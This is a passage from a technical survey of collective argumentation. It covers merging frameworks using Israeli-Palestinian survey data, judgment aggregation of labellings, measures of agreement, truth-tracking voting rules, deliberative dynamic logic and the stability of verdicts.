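| both clauses | 0.57 | 0.57 | **0.70** |

Cavatorta and Rago get the same order and the same zone in their version of the example. The agreement with both clauses ranks first. Recognition alone is also in the zone, although the Palestinian citizen ranks it last, because the Israeli citizen's strengths add up to 1.2 and the Palestinian citizen's to only 1.0. An agreement can therefore be "mutually acceptable" in this sense because one side wants it more than the other side minds. This also gives citizens a reason to exaggerate. If the Palestinian citizen raised both strengths by 0.2, recognition alone would leave the zone and the freeze alone would enter it. Cavatorta and Rago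 acknowledge the risk of manipulation and assume that citizens report their opinions truthfully.

The paper proves several guarantees for merging the frameworks of two citizens, who may each represent a homogeneous party. If a semantics satisfies balance and strict monotonicity, an agreement is in the zone when its supporters outweigh its attackers and outside it when its attackers outweigh or equal its supporters. The comparison matches arguments one to one, so the theorem doesn't cover some mixed cases. When both citizens endorse the same clauses, the agreement with exactly those clauses ranks above all others and is in the zone. When they disagree about every clause with equal strength, all agreements tie at 0.5 and the zone is empty.

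QEM is used instead of DF-QuAD because it is strictly monotonic. DF-QuAD combines two supporters of strengths $v_1$ and $v_2$ into $v_1 + v_2 - v_1 v_2$, which equals 1 if either supporter has strength 1. An agreement with one attacker and one supporter, both at full strength, would therefore stay at 0.5 however much more support it gained.

Swapping the clauses an agreement includes with those it leaves out turns all its supporters into attackers and all its attackers into supporters. The merged strengths of the two agreements therefore add up to 1, as the table shows, and one of them is in the zone unless both are exactly 0.5. Barring such ties, *half of all agreements are always in the zone*, however hostile the two sides are. The zone is empty under total disagreement only because the strengths balance perfectly, and a small change in a single strength would put half of all agreements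 in it. The size of the zone is therefore a poor measure of common ground, and the ranking is more informative. The paper mentions a variant that would require an agreement to improve on the status quo for each side, and in the table only the agreement with both clauses passes that test. It leaves the guarantees for this variant to future work.

The data come from *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025), which reports a survey of 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis conducted between March and May 2022. The survey covered eight clauses, each of which could be included or left out, giving 256 possible deals. Each respondent ranked eight deals and then placed the status quo among them. From these rankings, Cavatorta and colleagues estimated how much each society valued each clause, and found 55 deals that both societies preferred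 to the status quo. All 55 included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people. The deal with the largest joint gain added freedom of movement, unrestricted access to holy sites and a mutual release of prisoners. Among Israelis who had been victims of violence in the conflict or knew someone who had, fewer than 30 deals qualified, compared with 99 among other Israelis.

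For their first test, Cavatorta and Rago turned these estimates into clause strengths. If a share $\pi$ of one side prefers an agreement with the clause to the same agreement without it, the clause gets strength $|2\pi - 1|$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. They then compared the merged ranking of 64 agreements with a ranking by the share of respondents from both societies combined who had placed each agreement above the status quo. The two rankings had a moderate Spearman correlation of 0.448.

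The merged framework did worse at sorting agreements into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A pooled majority preferred 56 of the 64 agreements to the status quo, and the merged framework placed 63 above it, giving a precision of 0.873 and a recall of 0.982. The paper concedes that this was an easy target. Accepting all 64 agreements would have scored slightly higher on both measures (0.875 and 1). The figures imply that the framework accepted all eight agreements that the majority did not prefer and excluded only one, which the majority did prefer. The pooled benchmark is also generous, since enthusiasm on one side can make up for reluctance on the other. When Cavatorta and colleagues required both societies to prefer a deal, only about a fifth qualified.

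The second test added reasons for and against the eight clauses. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, found them in published opinion polls from 2024 and 2025, and people checked each one against its source. There were 14 reasons for the Israeli side, 12 of them against change, and 15 for the Palestinian side, 11 of them in favour of change. Each reason's base score was the share of people who held it, so "69% of Palestinians indicated satisfaction with prisoner release" became a supporter with a score of 0.69. Access to holy sites, the only change that both sides endorsed, appeared in the most agreements in the zone, followed by the release of prisoners. Cavatorta and Rago find this encouraging, but it follows almost directly from the arithmetic, because clauses with more net support raise the scores of the agreements that contain them.

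Recognition of Israel appeared in the fewest agreements in the zone, whereas in the 2022 survey it was part of every deal that both societies preferred. Opinions may well have changed after the October 2023 attack and the war in Gaza. The two methods also use different criteria. In the 2022 survey, a deal had to win over both Israelis and Palestinians, and recognition was the clause Israelis valued most. In the merged framework, strong Palestinian opposition to a clause can outweigh the Israeli wish for it.

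The model has other limits. The paper considers only acyclic frameworks, so citizens can't hold reasons that attack each other in a circle. Endorsement is binary, so the model can't represent a citizen who is undecided about a clause or would accept a prisoner release only together with a settlement freeze. If two citizens share a reason, the merged framework contains it twice. The number of agreements doubles with every clause, from 256 for eight clauses to more than a million for twenty. Computing the strengths in an acyclic graph takes time proportional to the graph's size, but the graph grows with the number of agreements. Finding the top-ranked agreement is easier than listing the zone, at least under QEM. Each clause adds its net support to $E$ if the agreement includes it and subtracts it if not, so the best agreement contains exactly the clauses whose endorsement across the two sides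 is stronger than the opposition to them.

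## One shared framework, different verdicts

Merging gives a group one graph, but the members can still disagree about which arguments in it to accept, for example when the graph is just two arguments that attack each other. Suppose everyone agrees on the arguments and attacks, each member submits a labelling, and the group needs a collective labelling. The obvious method is to vote on each argument.

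### What goes wrong when a group votes argument by argument

Caminada and Pigozzi, in *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, imagine three European leaders deciding whether to nationalise a failing bank. All three think nationalisation ($r$) is right exactly when the bank's survival is critical ($p$) and nationalisation is legal ($q$). The argumentation graph contains these three claims and their opposites, $\bar p$, $\bar q$ and $\bar r$. The claims $p$ and $\bar p$ attack each other, as do $q$ and $\bar q$. Both $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ attack $r$, and $r$ attacks $\bar r$.

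| | $p$: survival critical | $q$: legal | $r$: bail out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Peter | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Yves | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Jean-Claude | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each leader gives $\bar p$, $\bar q$ and $\bar r$ the opposite labels to $p$, $q$ and $r$, and each leader's labelling is valid. The majority labelling is not, because it rejects $r$ while also rejecting $r$'s only attackers, $\bar p$ and $\bar q$. The accepted set $\{p, q, \bar r\}$ does not defend $\bar r$ against the attack from $r$, so it is not admissible, and complete, grounded, preferred and stable semantics all rule it out.

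Social choice theorists call this the discursive dilemma, and it also arises under rules other than majority voting. Caminada and Pigozzi cite a theorem by List and Pettit about logically connected propositions, such as $p$, $q$ and $r$. No rule can simultaneously handle every combination of consistent opinions, always return a complete and consistent opinion, give all voters equal weight, and decide every proposition in the same way from the votes on it alone. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) proves similar impossibility results for labellings, where voters can also be undecided. It also studies plurality voting, which gives each argument its most popular label, and identifies restrictions on the graph that guarantee a legal labelling.

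Plurality voting never accepts two arguments that conflict. Suppose $x$ attacks $y$ and both win. Everyone who accepts $y$ has to reject $x$, so at least as many voters reject $x$ as accept $y$. Since $x$ won, more voters accept $x$ than reject it, so more accept $x$ than accept $y$. But everyone who accepts $x$ has to reject $y$, and the same reasoning shows that more accept $y$ than accept $x$, which is a contradiction. So when the vote goes wrong, the group's other labels don't justify one of its verdicts, as with the rejection of $r$.

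Caminada and Pigozzi object to the vote even when it yields a legal labelling. If Jan Peter changes his mind about $p$, the majority rejects $p$, accepts $q$ and rejects $r$, which is coherent. But Jean-Claude must then publicly defend a decision that he thinks is wrong. Caminada and Pigozzi don't think he is obliged to change his view, even if he regards his colleagues as being as intelligent and well informed as he is.

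### Outcomes that every member can defend

They therefore require the group's labelling to be *compatible* with each member's, meaning that the group never accepts an argument that a member rejects and never rejects one that a member accepts. A member who is undecided about an argument is compatible with any verdict on it. Their *sceptical* procedure works like a meeting with a chair:

1. The group accepts an argument if every member accepts it, rejects it if every member rejects it, and is otherwise undecided.
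2. The chair looks for verdicts that the group's own labelling no longer justifies, namely an accepted argument with an attacker that the group doesn't reject, or a rejected argument with no attacker that the group accepts. The group retracts these to "undecided". This may undermine other verdicts, so the chair repeats the check until nothing more has to go.

The order of the retractions does not affect the result, which is always the most committed admissible labelling whose acceptances and rejections every member shares.

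The *credulous* procedure changes only step 1. The group accepts an argument if at least one member accepts it and nobody rejects it, and rejects an argument if at least one member rejects it and nobody accepts it. The retractions then proceed as before. A *super credulous* version adds a final step, in which the group accepts an undecided argument once it has rejected all of that argument's attackers, and rejects an undecided argument once it has accepted one of them.

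The three procedures give different results on one of Caminada and Pigozzi's examples, which can be illustrated with a trial. Two witnesses say they saw Alex at the scene ($t_1$ and $t_2$). Each testimony and the claim that its witness is unreliable ($u_1$ and $u_2$) attack each other. Both testimonies attack the argument that Alex was never there ($n$), which attacks the argument that Alex is guilty ($g$). One juror has made up her mind only about the first witness, and the other only about the second.

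| | $u_1$ | $t_1$ | $u_2$ | $t_2$ | $n$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | accepted | rejected | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Juror 2 | undecided | undecided | accepted | rejected | undecided | undecided |
| Sceptical | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Credulous | accepted | rejected | accepted | rejected | undecided | undecided |
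| Super credulous | accepted | rejected | accepted | rejected | accepted | rejected |

The credulous outcome combines what the jurors know but leaves out the obvious conclusion, so it is admissible but not complete. The super credulous outcome clears Alex. Neither juror had reached that verdict alone, but both can defend it because it contradicts nothing either of them believes.

Going further than this would mean choosing arbitrarily. Suppose instead that one juror accepts $u_1$, the other accepts $t_1$, and neither has a view on the second witness. The group could then accept either $u_2$ or $t_2$, and either choice would be compatible with both jurors' views.

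### The price in undecided arguments

In the bailout case, all three procedures leave every argument undecided, so the leaders reach no decision. Each of the six arguments has at least one leader for it and one against, so step 1 leaves them all undecided, and the final step of the super credulous procedure has no decided arguments to build on.

The group may even have to abstain on arguments its members agree about. In the earlier graph, $b$ and $c$ attack each other, both attack $d$, and $d$ attacks $e$. One agent accepts $b$ and $e$, the other accepts $c$ and $e$, and both reject $d$. After step 1 the group rejects $d$, accepts $e$ and is undecided about $b$ and $c$. The chair then retracts the rejection of $d$ because the group accepts none of its attackers. Since the group no longer rejects $d$, which attacks $e$, the chair also retracts the acceptance of $e$.

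Losing the agreement on $e$ may not be a defect. Caminada and Pigozzi cite the philosopher Horty, who considers a conclusion less secure when people reach it by incompatible arguments than when they share one. They also cite a court case devised by Nehring, in which a defendant owes damages only if there was a duty of care, negligence and resulting harm. Each of three judges denies a different condition, so all three deny damages, but a two-to-one majority affirms each condition. If the conditions are independent questions of fact, Nehring thinks the court may rightly override its unanimous verdict. He gives unanimity more weight when the members have a shared self-interest in the outcome. By that test, losing the agreement on $e$ should matter more to a group choosing a restaurant than to a court.

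None of these procedures depends on how many members hold a view. A single member who is undecided about everything makes the sceptical outcome completely undecided, even if all the others agree. Under the credulous procedures that member has no influence, but a member who rejects an argument can stop the group from accepting it, however many others accept it. Caminada and Pigozzi show more generally that if member A's labelling contains all of member B's verdicts, and perhaps others, A's presence doesn't affect the sceptical outcome and B's doesn't affect the credulous one.

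In a large and varied group, the votes may not affect the outcome. If every complete labelling of the graph has at least one supporter, the sceptical outcome is the grounded labelling, and both credulous outcomes correspond to the ideal extension. The grounded labelling and the ideal extension can be computed from the graph alone.

### Degrees of agreement

A group may agree on enough to act even if it can't agree on everything. In *Disagree and Commit*, Kampik and Nieves (2025) measure how close a group comes to agreement. The title is a management slogan for debating a decision and then carrying it out together, even if some people still object.

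Let $T$ be the *topic*, the set of arguments the group cares about. The similarity of two sets of arguments is the share of $T$ on which they match, with an argument counting as a match if both sets include it or both leave it out. An agent's *satisfaction* with a proposed set $S$ is the similarity between $S$ and whichever of the agent's own extensions is closest to it:

$$\phi_i(S) = \max_{E \,\in\, \text{extensions of agent } i} \text{similarity}(E, S).$$

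The *degree of minimal agreement* is the satisfaction of the least satisfied agent under the proposal that is best for that purpose,

$$\max_{S \subseteq T}\ \min_i\ \phi_i(S),$$

and the degrees of mean and median agreement replace the minimum by the mean or the median.

In one of the paper's examples, three managers discuss strategic initiatives $a$, $b$ and $c$. At first there are no attacks, so the managers accept all the initiatives and every degree of agreement is 1. Then two self-contradictory objections come up. Objection $d$ attacks itself and $a$. Objection $e$ attacks itself, $b$ and $c$, and $b$ and $c$ attack it back.

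The managers turn out to reason by different semantics. For the manager who uses grounded semantics, every argument now has an attacker, so there is nowhere to start and she accepts nothing. The one who uses preferred semantics accepts $\{b,c\}$, since $b$ and $c$ defend themselves against $e$ but nothing answers $d$. The last uses *stage* semantics, which looks for a conflict-free set that, together with the arguments it attacks, covers as much of the graph as possible. Such a set doesn't have to defend its members, so he still accepts $\{a,b,c\}$. Their satisfaction with four possible proposals is:

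| Proposal | Stage | Preferred | Grounded | Lowest | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a,b,c\}$ | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 5/9 | **2/3** |
| $\{b,c\}$ | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | **1/3** | **2/3** | **2/3** |
| $\{b\}$ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | **1/3** | 5/9 | **2/3** |
| $\emptyset$ | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 4/9 | 1/3 |

No other proposal does better on any of the measures, so minimal agreement has fallen from 1 to 1/3, and mean and median agreement to 2/3. The managers did not change their standards; they had agreed only because the difference between their semantics did not matter on the original graph.

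Kampik and Nieves suggest that agents can protect an agreement by committing to keep what they have accepted unless a properly defended argument attacks it. Neither $d$ nor $e$ is properly defended, so all three managers continue to accept $a$, $b$ and $c$, even though two of them then accept more than their own semantics would allow.

Agents can also rank values differently. In value-based argumentation, each argument promotes a value, and an agent ignores an attack if it ranks the target's value above the attacker's. The agents share a graph, but each reasons with a copy that leaves out the attacks it ignores. If $a$ and $b$ attack each other, an agent who ranks $a$'s value higher accepts $a$, and one with the opposite ranking accepts $b$. Their agreement on the topic $\{a,b\}$ is at most 1/2. In the paper's example, a new argument $d$ then attacks $a$, and neither agent ignores the attack.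 Both now accept $b$ and $d$, and agreement rises to 1. New arguments can therefore raise or lower agreement.

Kampik and Nieves state that minimal agreement never drops below $\lfloor |T|/2 \rfloor / |T|$, which is 1/2 for a topic of two arguments. This holds for two agents, because a compromise can always match each of them on at least that share of the topic, but it can fail for larger groups. Suppose four agents all accept the topic arguments $a$ and $b$, and then $c$ is added in mutual attack with $a$, and $d$ in mutual attack with $b$. If the agents rank the new values differently, one can accept both topic arguments, another only $a$, another only $b$, and the last neither. Any conclusion the group proposes then contradicts one agent on both arguments, so minimal agreement falls from 1 to 0. The paper's general limits on how much agreement can be lost rely on the same bound and need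 a similar restriction.

In its simulations, which used three agents and randomly generated graphs and value rankings, median agreement was the most stable and minimal agreement the least. Adding new arguments to the topic made agreement less stable, but adding more arguments to the graph had no clear effect.

The measure shows only whether two agents could adopt the same position, not whether they have. Satisfaction depends only on an agent's closest extension, so two agents who both use preferred semantics on the same graph always score 1, even if one has settled on $\{i_1\}$ and the other on $\{a\}$ in the quarrel about recognition.

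### Voting on arguments to find the truth

*Collective Satisfaction Semantics for Opinion Based Argumentation* (Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) introduced opinion-based argumentation, a model in which people vote on the arguments of a shared graph. Each voter gives each argument 1 (accept), −1 (reject) or 0 (abstain). A rule called a *collective opinion semantics* then uses the graph and the votes to select one or more sets of arguments. Most of these rules choose among the graph's extensions, which are coherent sets of arguments, so they can't produce an incoherent result like the majority's view on the bailout.

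In *Truth-Tracking Evaluation in Opinion-Based Argumentation*, Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues (2026) tested how often such rules find the truth. They use the example of a trial with two suspects, X and Y, and four arguments: fingerprints on the safe match X ($a$), X has an alibi ($b$), a witness saw Y leave the scene alone ($c$), and the witness is unreliable ($d$). The preferred extensions are $\{a,d\}$ (X is guilty), $\{b,c\}$ (Y is guilty) and $\{b,d\}$ (neither is), and exactly one of them matches the facts.

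The rule that did best scores each extension by how often votes match it minus how often they oppose it, summed over all voters and arguments. If $m(x)$ is the number of votes for $x$ minus the number against, the total for an extension $E$ is

$$\sum_{x \in E} m(x) - \sum_{x \notin E} m(x) = 2\sum_{x \in E} m(x) - \sum_{x} m(x).$$

The last term is the same for every extension, so the rule picks the extension whose members have the highest total net vote. Suppose four of five jurors accept the fingerprints, three accept the alibi, three think the witness unreliable, and two believe the witness, with no abstentions. The net votes are +3 for $a$, +1 for $b$, +1 for $d$ and −1 for $c$. A plain majority accepts $a$, $b$ and $d$, although the fingerprints and the alibi conflict. The earlier proof about plurality voting doesn't apply, because jurors here may accept conflicting arguments. The extensions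 score 4 for $\{a,d\}$, −4 for $\{b,c\}$ and 0 for $\{b,d\}$, so the rule picks $\{a,d\}$ and X is found guilty.

The test compared this rule with several others:

- *Leximin satisfaction* uses the same score for each voter but favours the extension that is best for the least satisfied voter, then the next least satisfied, and so on.
- *Approval voting*, from Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, scores an extension by the share of each voter's accepted arguments that it contains.
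- *Attack removal* deletes every attack from an argument with a lower share of favourable votes on one with a higher share, then computes extensions as usual.
- *Labelling aggregation* is Caminada and Pigozzi's super credulous procedure.

There were two baselines: returning all extensions without looking at the votes, and plain majority voting without looking at the graph.

Rossie and colleagues generated 726 random graphs with 5 to 40 arguments and at least two preferred extensions each. They picked one extension at random as the truth and created 100 voters who didn't abstain. A voter's *reliability* is the share of arguments on which the vote matches the truth, and they varied the average reliability from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Testing each graph at all 11 levels under two semantics, preferred and complete, gave 15,972 test cases. A rule scored 1 for returning only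 the true extension, $1/k$ for returning it among $k$ extensions, and 0 for missing it.

Returning all preferred extensions scored about 30%. The main results for the rules that use both votes and graph were:

| Rule | Truth is a preferred extension | Truth is a complete extension |
|---|---|---|
| Summed satisfaction | above 95% at 60% reliability, near-perfect from 70% | levels off at 98% |
| Leximin satisfaction | needs slightly more reliable voters | remains strong |
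| Attack removal | near-perfect from 70% | about 70% even with perfect voters |
| Approval voting | near-perfect from about 80% | about 70% even with perfect voters |

Complete extensions are harder because one can contain another. If the truth is $\{a\}$ and $\{a,b\}$ is also an extension, a voter who accepts only $a$ gives both extensions a perfect approval score. Summed satisfaction also counts the vote against $b$, so it can distinguish the two.

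The best rule also depends on how reliable the voters are. Leximin outperformed summed satisfaction when average reliability was 50% or lower, and it worked well on graphs with no more than about ten extensions. On graphs with many extensions, summed satisfaction and attack removal lost at most 10 percentage points, while the other rules lost about 40 on average. At 60% reliability, summed satisfaction found the truth in 50–60% of cases with five voters and in nearly 90% with twenty.

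With five voters, plain majority voting almost never got every argument right. For 100 voters at 60% reliability, the paper gives the method's accuracy as 25% in one place and about 70% in another. The higher figure looks more plausible. With that many voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time on any single argument, but it is right on all the arguments in a 40-argument graph less than half the time. Summed satisfaction only has to choose among the extensions, which explains a large part of its advantage.

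Labelling aggregation scored poorly until every voter was perfect. Among 100 fallible voters, practically every argument has someone who accepts it and someone who rejects it, so the group starts out undecided about practically all of them. The procedure then fills in what follows from the graph, which gives the grounded extension whatever the votes were. When a graph has several preferred extensions, the grounded extension is never one of them, so the procedure can't return the right answer. Caminada and Pigozzi designed it to overrule nobody, so that members would not have to defend what they disbelieve, but this also prevents it from correcting their mistakes.

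They do discuss the case for overruling people. The Condorcet jury theorem holds that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently and are each right more often than not, a large majority is almost certainly right. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, they reply that whether someone should yield to a majority depends on the belief. Someone who remembers a black getaway car should probably give way to several equally reliable witnesses who saw a blue one. But a view on the death penalty is tied to many other convictions, so being outnumbered is a weaker reason to abandon it.

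The simulation also suits summed satisfaction particularly well. If voters err independently, are equally likely to be wrong about any argument, and are right more than half the time, the extension with the most matching votes is also the one most likely to be true. The simulated voters nearly meet these conditions, because each one's errors fall on randomly chosen arguments. Real jurors who all trust the same lying witness will make the same mistake, and adding more such jurors won't correct it. The test also assumes that the truth is one of the graph's extensions, which may be false if the group has overlooked an argument or misjudged an attack. Rossie and colleagues used synthetic data because no real debates with a known true extension were available.

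## Building a joint framework one argument at a time

Voting on labels requires a shared graph. Merging produces one in a single calculation, but most groups build theirs as they talk. Somebody raises an argument, the group decides which attacks connect it to earlier arguments, and then somebody raises the next one. Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn describe this process with *deliberative dynamic logic*, a formal language for statements about how a deliberation could continue. They ask which joint frameworks a group could reach if it followed almost no rules, rather than trying to design a good procedure.

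### Faithfulness and the number of possible consensuses

Each agent $a$ has a view $V_a$, which is the set of attacks it sees. The stock of arguments may be infinite. Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn decline to require that a consensus follow the majority, because a lone dissenter sometimes persuades everyone else. The one requirement they keep is *faithfulness*. A framework $F$ is a possible consensus if

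$$\bigcap_a V_a \subseteq F \subseteq \bigcup_a V_a,$$

that is, if it contains every attack that all agents see and no attack that none of them sees. Majority voting on attacks always gives a faithful framework, and so does copying one agent's view.

An attack is *contested* if some agents see it and others don't. Faithfulness determines all the other attacks, but the group can include or omit each contested one, so $k$ contested attacks allow $2^k$ possible consensuses. If one agent thinks that six arguments all attack each other and another agent sees no attacks among them, $k$ is 30 and there are more than a billion possible consensuses.

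In the earlier dispute over $p$ and $q$, one agent sees only $p \to q$ and the other only $q \to p$. Both attacks are contested, so there are four possible consensuses:

| Attacks in the consensus | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|
| none | $\{p,q\}$ |
| $p \to q$ | $\{p\}$ |
| $q \to p$ | $\{q\}$ |
| both | $\{p\}$ and $\{q\}$ |

Neither agent holds the first or the last of these frameworks. In the first, the group can accept both arguments, even though each agent thinks one defeats the other. Faithfulness allows this because it applies to each attack separately.

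For the same reason, faithfulness doesn't guarantee that the group keeps a verdict all its members share. Like the majority vote in Alex's trial, a faithful group can keep the testimony's attack on the alibi and drop every reply to it, even though all its members accept the alibi. Faithfulness combines unanimity and groundedness, two of Chen and Endriss's axioms, so their dictatorship theorem about acceptable arguments applies to every faithful rule that decides each attack independently.

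### How a deliberation proceeds

The joint framework starts empty. At each step, the group picks an argument $x$ and adds it to the set $S$ of arguments already added. It also adds attacks among the arguments in $S \cup \{x\}$, which must include every attack that all agents see and may include any contested ones.

The group can also pick an argument that is already in play, and a step can add a contested attack between two old arguments. No step can remove an attack, so the group can later add a contested attack it left out but cannot withdraw one it included. In the example, suppose the group has introduced $p$ and $q$ with only $p \to q$, so that $p$ wins. It can later add $q \to p$, which produces a deadlock. Once both arguments are in play, the deadlock is the only outcome that can't change further. The ban on removing attacks is hard to defend as a picture of real debate, where people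 do withdraw objections.

The logic has two kinds of operator. White ones describe what the group could do next, and black ones describe the extensions of the joint framework as it stands:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\langle p \rangle \varphi$ | the group can introduce $p$ in a way that makes $\varphi$ true |
| $[p]\varphi$ | however the group introduces $p$, $\varphi$ is true afterwards |
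| $\Diamond \varphi$ | the group can introduce some argument in a way that makes $\varphi$ true |
| $\Box \varphi$ | whichever argument comes next, and however it enters, $\varphi$ is true afterwards |
| $\blacklozenge \alpha$ | $\alpha$ is true in at least one extension |
| $\blacksquare \alpha$ | $\alpha$ is false in no extension |

The last line is weaker than it looks. The logic gives accepted arguments the value 1, rejected ones 0 and undecided ones ½, so $\blacksquare p$ means only that no extension rejects $p$. It holds even before anyone has mentioned $p$, because arguments that are not yet in play count as undecided. Sceptical acceptance takes a longer formula. Inside the black operators, Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn use the three-valued logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, in which $\neg\alpha$ has the value $1 - v(\alpha)$ and $\alpha \to \beta$ has the value

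$$\min\{1,\; 1 - v(\alpha) + v(\beta)\}.$$

The formula $p \to \neg p$ then has value 0 if $p$ is accepted and 1 otherwise, so $\neg\blacklozenge(p \to \neg p)$ means that every extension accepts $p$. In the two-agent example, once both arguments are in the framework, each preferred extension either accepts or rejects each argument, so the difference disappears and $\blacksquare p$ also means that every preferred extension accepts $p$.

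### When the order of moves matters

Consider two statements about this example, starting from the empty framework:

- $[q]\langle p \rangle \blacksquare p$: whatever happens with $q$, the group can then introduce $p$ so that $p$ wins.
- $\langle p \rangle [q] \blacksquare p$: the group can introduce $p$ so that $p$ wins whatever happens with $q$.

Only the first of these claims is true. If $q$ is already in the framework, the group can add $p$ with the attack $p \to q$ and leave out $q \to p$. If $p$ comes first, the group may later add $q$ with only $q \to p$, and $p$ loses. No way of introducing $p$ can prevent this, because $p \to q$ cannot be added before $q$ is. The same holds for $q$ with the roles reversed, so whoever decides which attacks are added with the later argument has the advantage.

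Yet the order of the arguments does not restrict where the group can end up. Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn list four formulas that are true at every point of every deliberation:

1. $\langle p \rangle \langle q \rangle \varphi \leftrightarrow \langle q \rangle \langle p \rangle \varphi$. Introducing $p$ and then $q$ can lead to the same results as introducing $q$ and then $p$.
2. $\langle p \rangle [q] \varphi \to [q] \langle p \rangle \varphi$. If the group can introduce $p$ so that $\varphi$ holds however $q$ follows, it can also reach $\varphi$ when $q$ comes first.
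3. $\Diamond \Box \varphi \to \Box \Diamond \varphi$. The same holds when the formula doesn't name the arguments.
4. $\langle p \rangle \langle p \rangle \varphi \to \langle p \rangle \varphi$. Whatever the group can achieve by introducing $p$ twice, it can achieve by introducing it once.

All four formulas hold because attacks only accumulate. For the second, suppose that introducing $p$ with the attacks $X$ ensures that $\varphi$ will hold after $q$ is introduced, whatever attacks come with $q$. If $q$ comes first and brings the attacks $Y$, the group can still introduce $p$ with $X$. It could have reached the same framework by adding $X$ first and $Y$ second, so $\varphi$ holds there. The converse of the second formula is false, as the example shows. The same outcomes are therefore *possible* whatever the order of the arguments, but which outcomes someone can *guarantee* depends on the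 order of the decisions.

### Checking a formula when there are infinitely many arguments

Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn prove that when a deliberation starts from the empty framework, only arguments within $n$ attacks of those whose status a formula mentions can affect whether the formula is true. Here $n$ is the formula's depth, meaning the largest number of white operators nested inside one another. Checking the formula therefore doesn't require searching the infinite space of arguments that anyone could raise, even though the operator $\Diamond$ covers all of them.

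This is because a formula of depth $n$ describes at most $n$ steps, which can introduce at most $n$ arguments. An argument more than $n$ attacks away can't influence the verdict because those steps can't complete the chain that would connect it. In the chain about Alex, the witness's unreliability is three attacks away from the charge, so it can't affect a formula of depth two about Alex's guilt. All arguments outside the neighbourhood are irrelevant in the same way, and one of them can stand in for the rest.

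Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn require that no agent see infinitely many attackers of any argument, so that the neighbourhood is finite. But their definition of the neighbourhood follows attacks in both directions, so an argument that attacks infinitely many others could also make it infinite. The safe condition is that each argument has finitely many attackers and attacks finitely many others.

They also require a semantics that treats unconnected parts of a graph separately, so that each extension of the whole combines one extension from every part. Stable semantics meets this condition, but the result still fails under it. If an argument attacks itself and nothing else attacks it, the entire graph has no stable extension, and $\blacklozenge p$ becomes false even if that argument has no connection to $p$. This problem doesn't arise for grounded and preferred semantics.

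Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn prove that the check only has to cover a finite part of the space. They call the check tractable, but that part can still be enormous, because each contested attack in the neighbourhood doubles the number of frameworks.

### Verdicts that survive all further deliberation

A group that has agreed on something would like to know whether the agreement will last. The formula $\Diamond\Box\varphi$ expresses a limited form of lasting agreement. It means that the group can make a move after which $\varphi$ survives any single further move, though it may not survive two. Each extra box covers one more move, so if only $m$ arguments remained, $m$ boxes in a row would cover every possible continuation. If the supply of arguments is unlimited, no fixed number of boxes is enough. Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn call this the main limit of their logic and propose a new operator, $\Box^*$,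 for "after any number of further moves". They leave it to future work and expect it to be much harder to handle.

Mailly and Rossit (2020), in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*, make the idea precise for a finite set of arguments. They start with all the arguments that could come up and the attacks between them. At any point in a debate, some of these arguments have been put forward, and the possible futures are the frameworks that contain those arguments and any subset of the others. The debate is *stable* with respect to an argument if the argument is accepted in all of these futures or in none of them. Acceptance can be credulous or sceptical, under any semantics.

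In the earlier example about Alex, whether the group can safely stop after hearing three of the four arguments depends on which three it has heard. The arguments are the charge $x_0$, the alibi $x_1$, the testimony $x_2$ and the witness's unreliability $x_3$, and each one after the charge attacks the one before it. If the group has heard the charge, the alibi and the testimony, it finds Alex guilty, but this verdict isn't stable because $x_3$ would overturn it. If it has heard the charge, the alibi and the witness's unreliability, it clears Alex, and this verdict is stable because the only argument still to come is the testimony, which $x_3$ would defeat.

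Mailly and Rossit assume that everyone sees the same attacks. *Incomplete argumentation frameworks* remove this restriction by dividing both arguments and attacks into certain and uncertain ones. A *completion* includes or excludes each uncertain element. When all the arguments are in play, and attacks count as certain if everyone sees them and uncertain if they are contested, the completions are exactly the $2^k$ faithful consensuses. Partway through a deliberation, the arguments nobody has raised also count as uncertain, and any contested attack that the group has already included becomes certain. The completions are then all the frameworks that the group could still reach. A verdict that is the same in every completion therefore survives all further deliberation, as $\Box^*$ was meant to express.

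A verdict can be stable while the group still disagrees about attacks. Suppose one juror thinks that the testimony contradicts the alibi and that the witness's poor eyesight discredits the testimony, while another juror sees no attacks at all. The alibi stands in three of the four possible consensuses. If the jurors come to agree that poor eyesight discredits the testimony, the alibi stands in both remaining consensuses. They can then leave open whether the testimony contradicts the alibi, because that dispute has become *irrelevant*, meaning that settling it either way would not change the verdict.

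Knowing that a verdict is stable can also keep an agent from making a bad move. Mailly and Rossit describe a negotiation over three offers, each supported by one argument ($p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$). Agent 2 likes the first offer best and the second next best. Agent 1 has attacked $p_1$ with three arguments. Agent 2 can answer one of them with $a_4$, but $a_4$ also attacks $p_2$. Two more arguments, $a_5$ and $a_6$, would answer the other attacks on $p_1$, but they attack each other, so no extension can contain both. This means $p_1$ cannot be accepted however the debate continues. An agent who sees this will withhold $a_4$ and propose the second offer, whereas one who looks only at the current state of the debate will use $a_4$ and weaken the case for her own second choice.

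### How hard it is to detect stability

The obvious way to test for stability is to check every completion, but there may be exponentially many. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* establishes how much better an algorithm can do. The table compares the tasks of deciding whether an argument is accepted in one known framework, whether it is accepted in every completion, and whether settling a particular uncertainty in a particular way could affect its acceptance.

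| Semantics and type of acceptance | One known framework | Every completion | Relevance of an uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| grounded | P | coNP | NP |
| stable, sceptical | coNP | coNP | $\Sigma_2^p$ |
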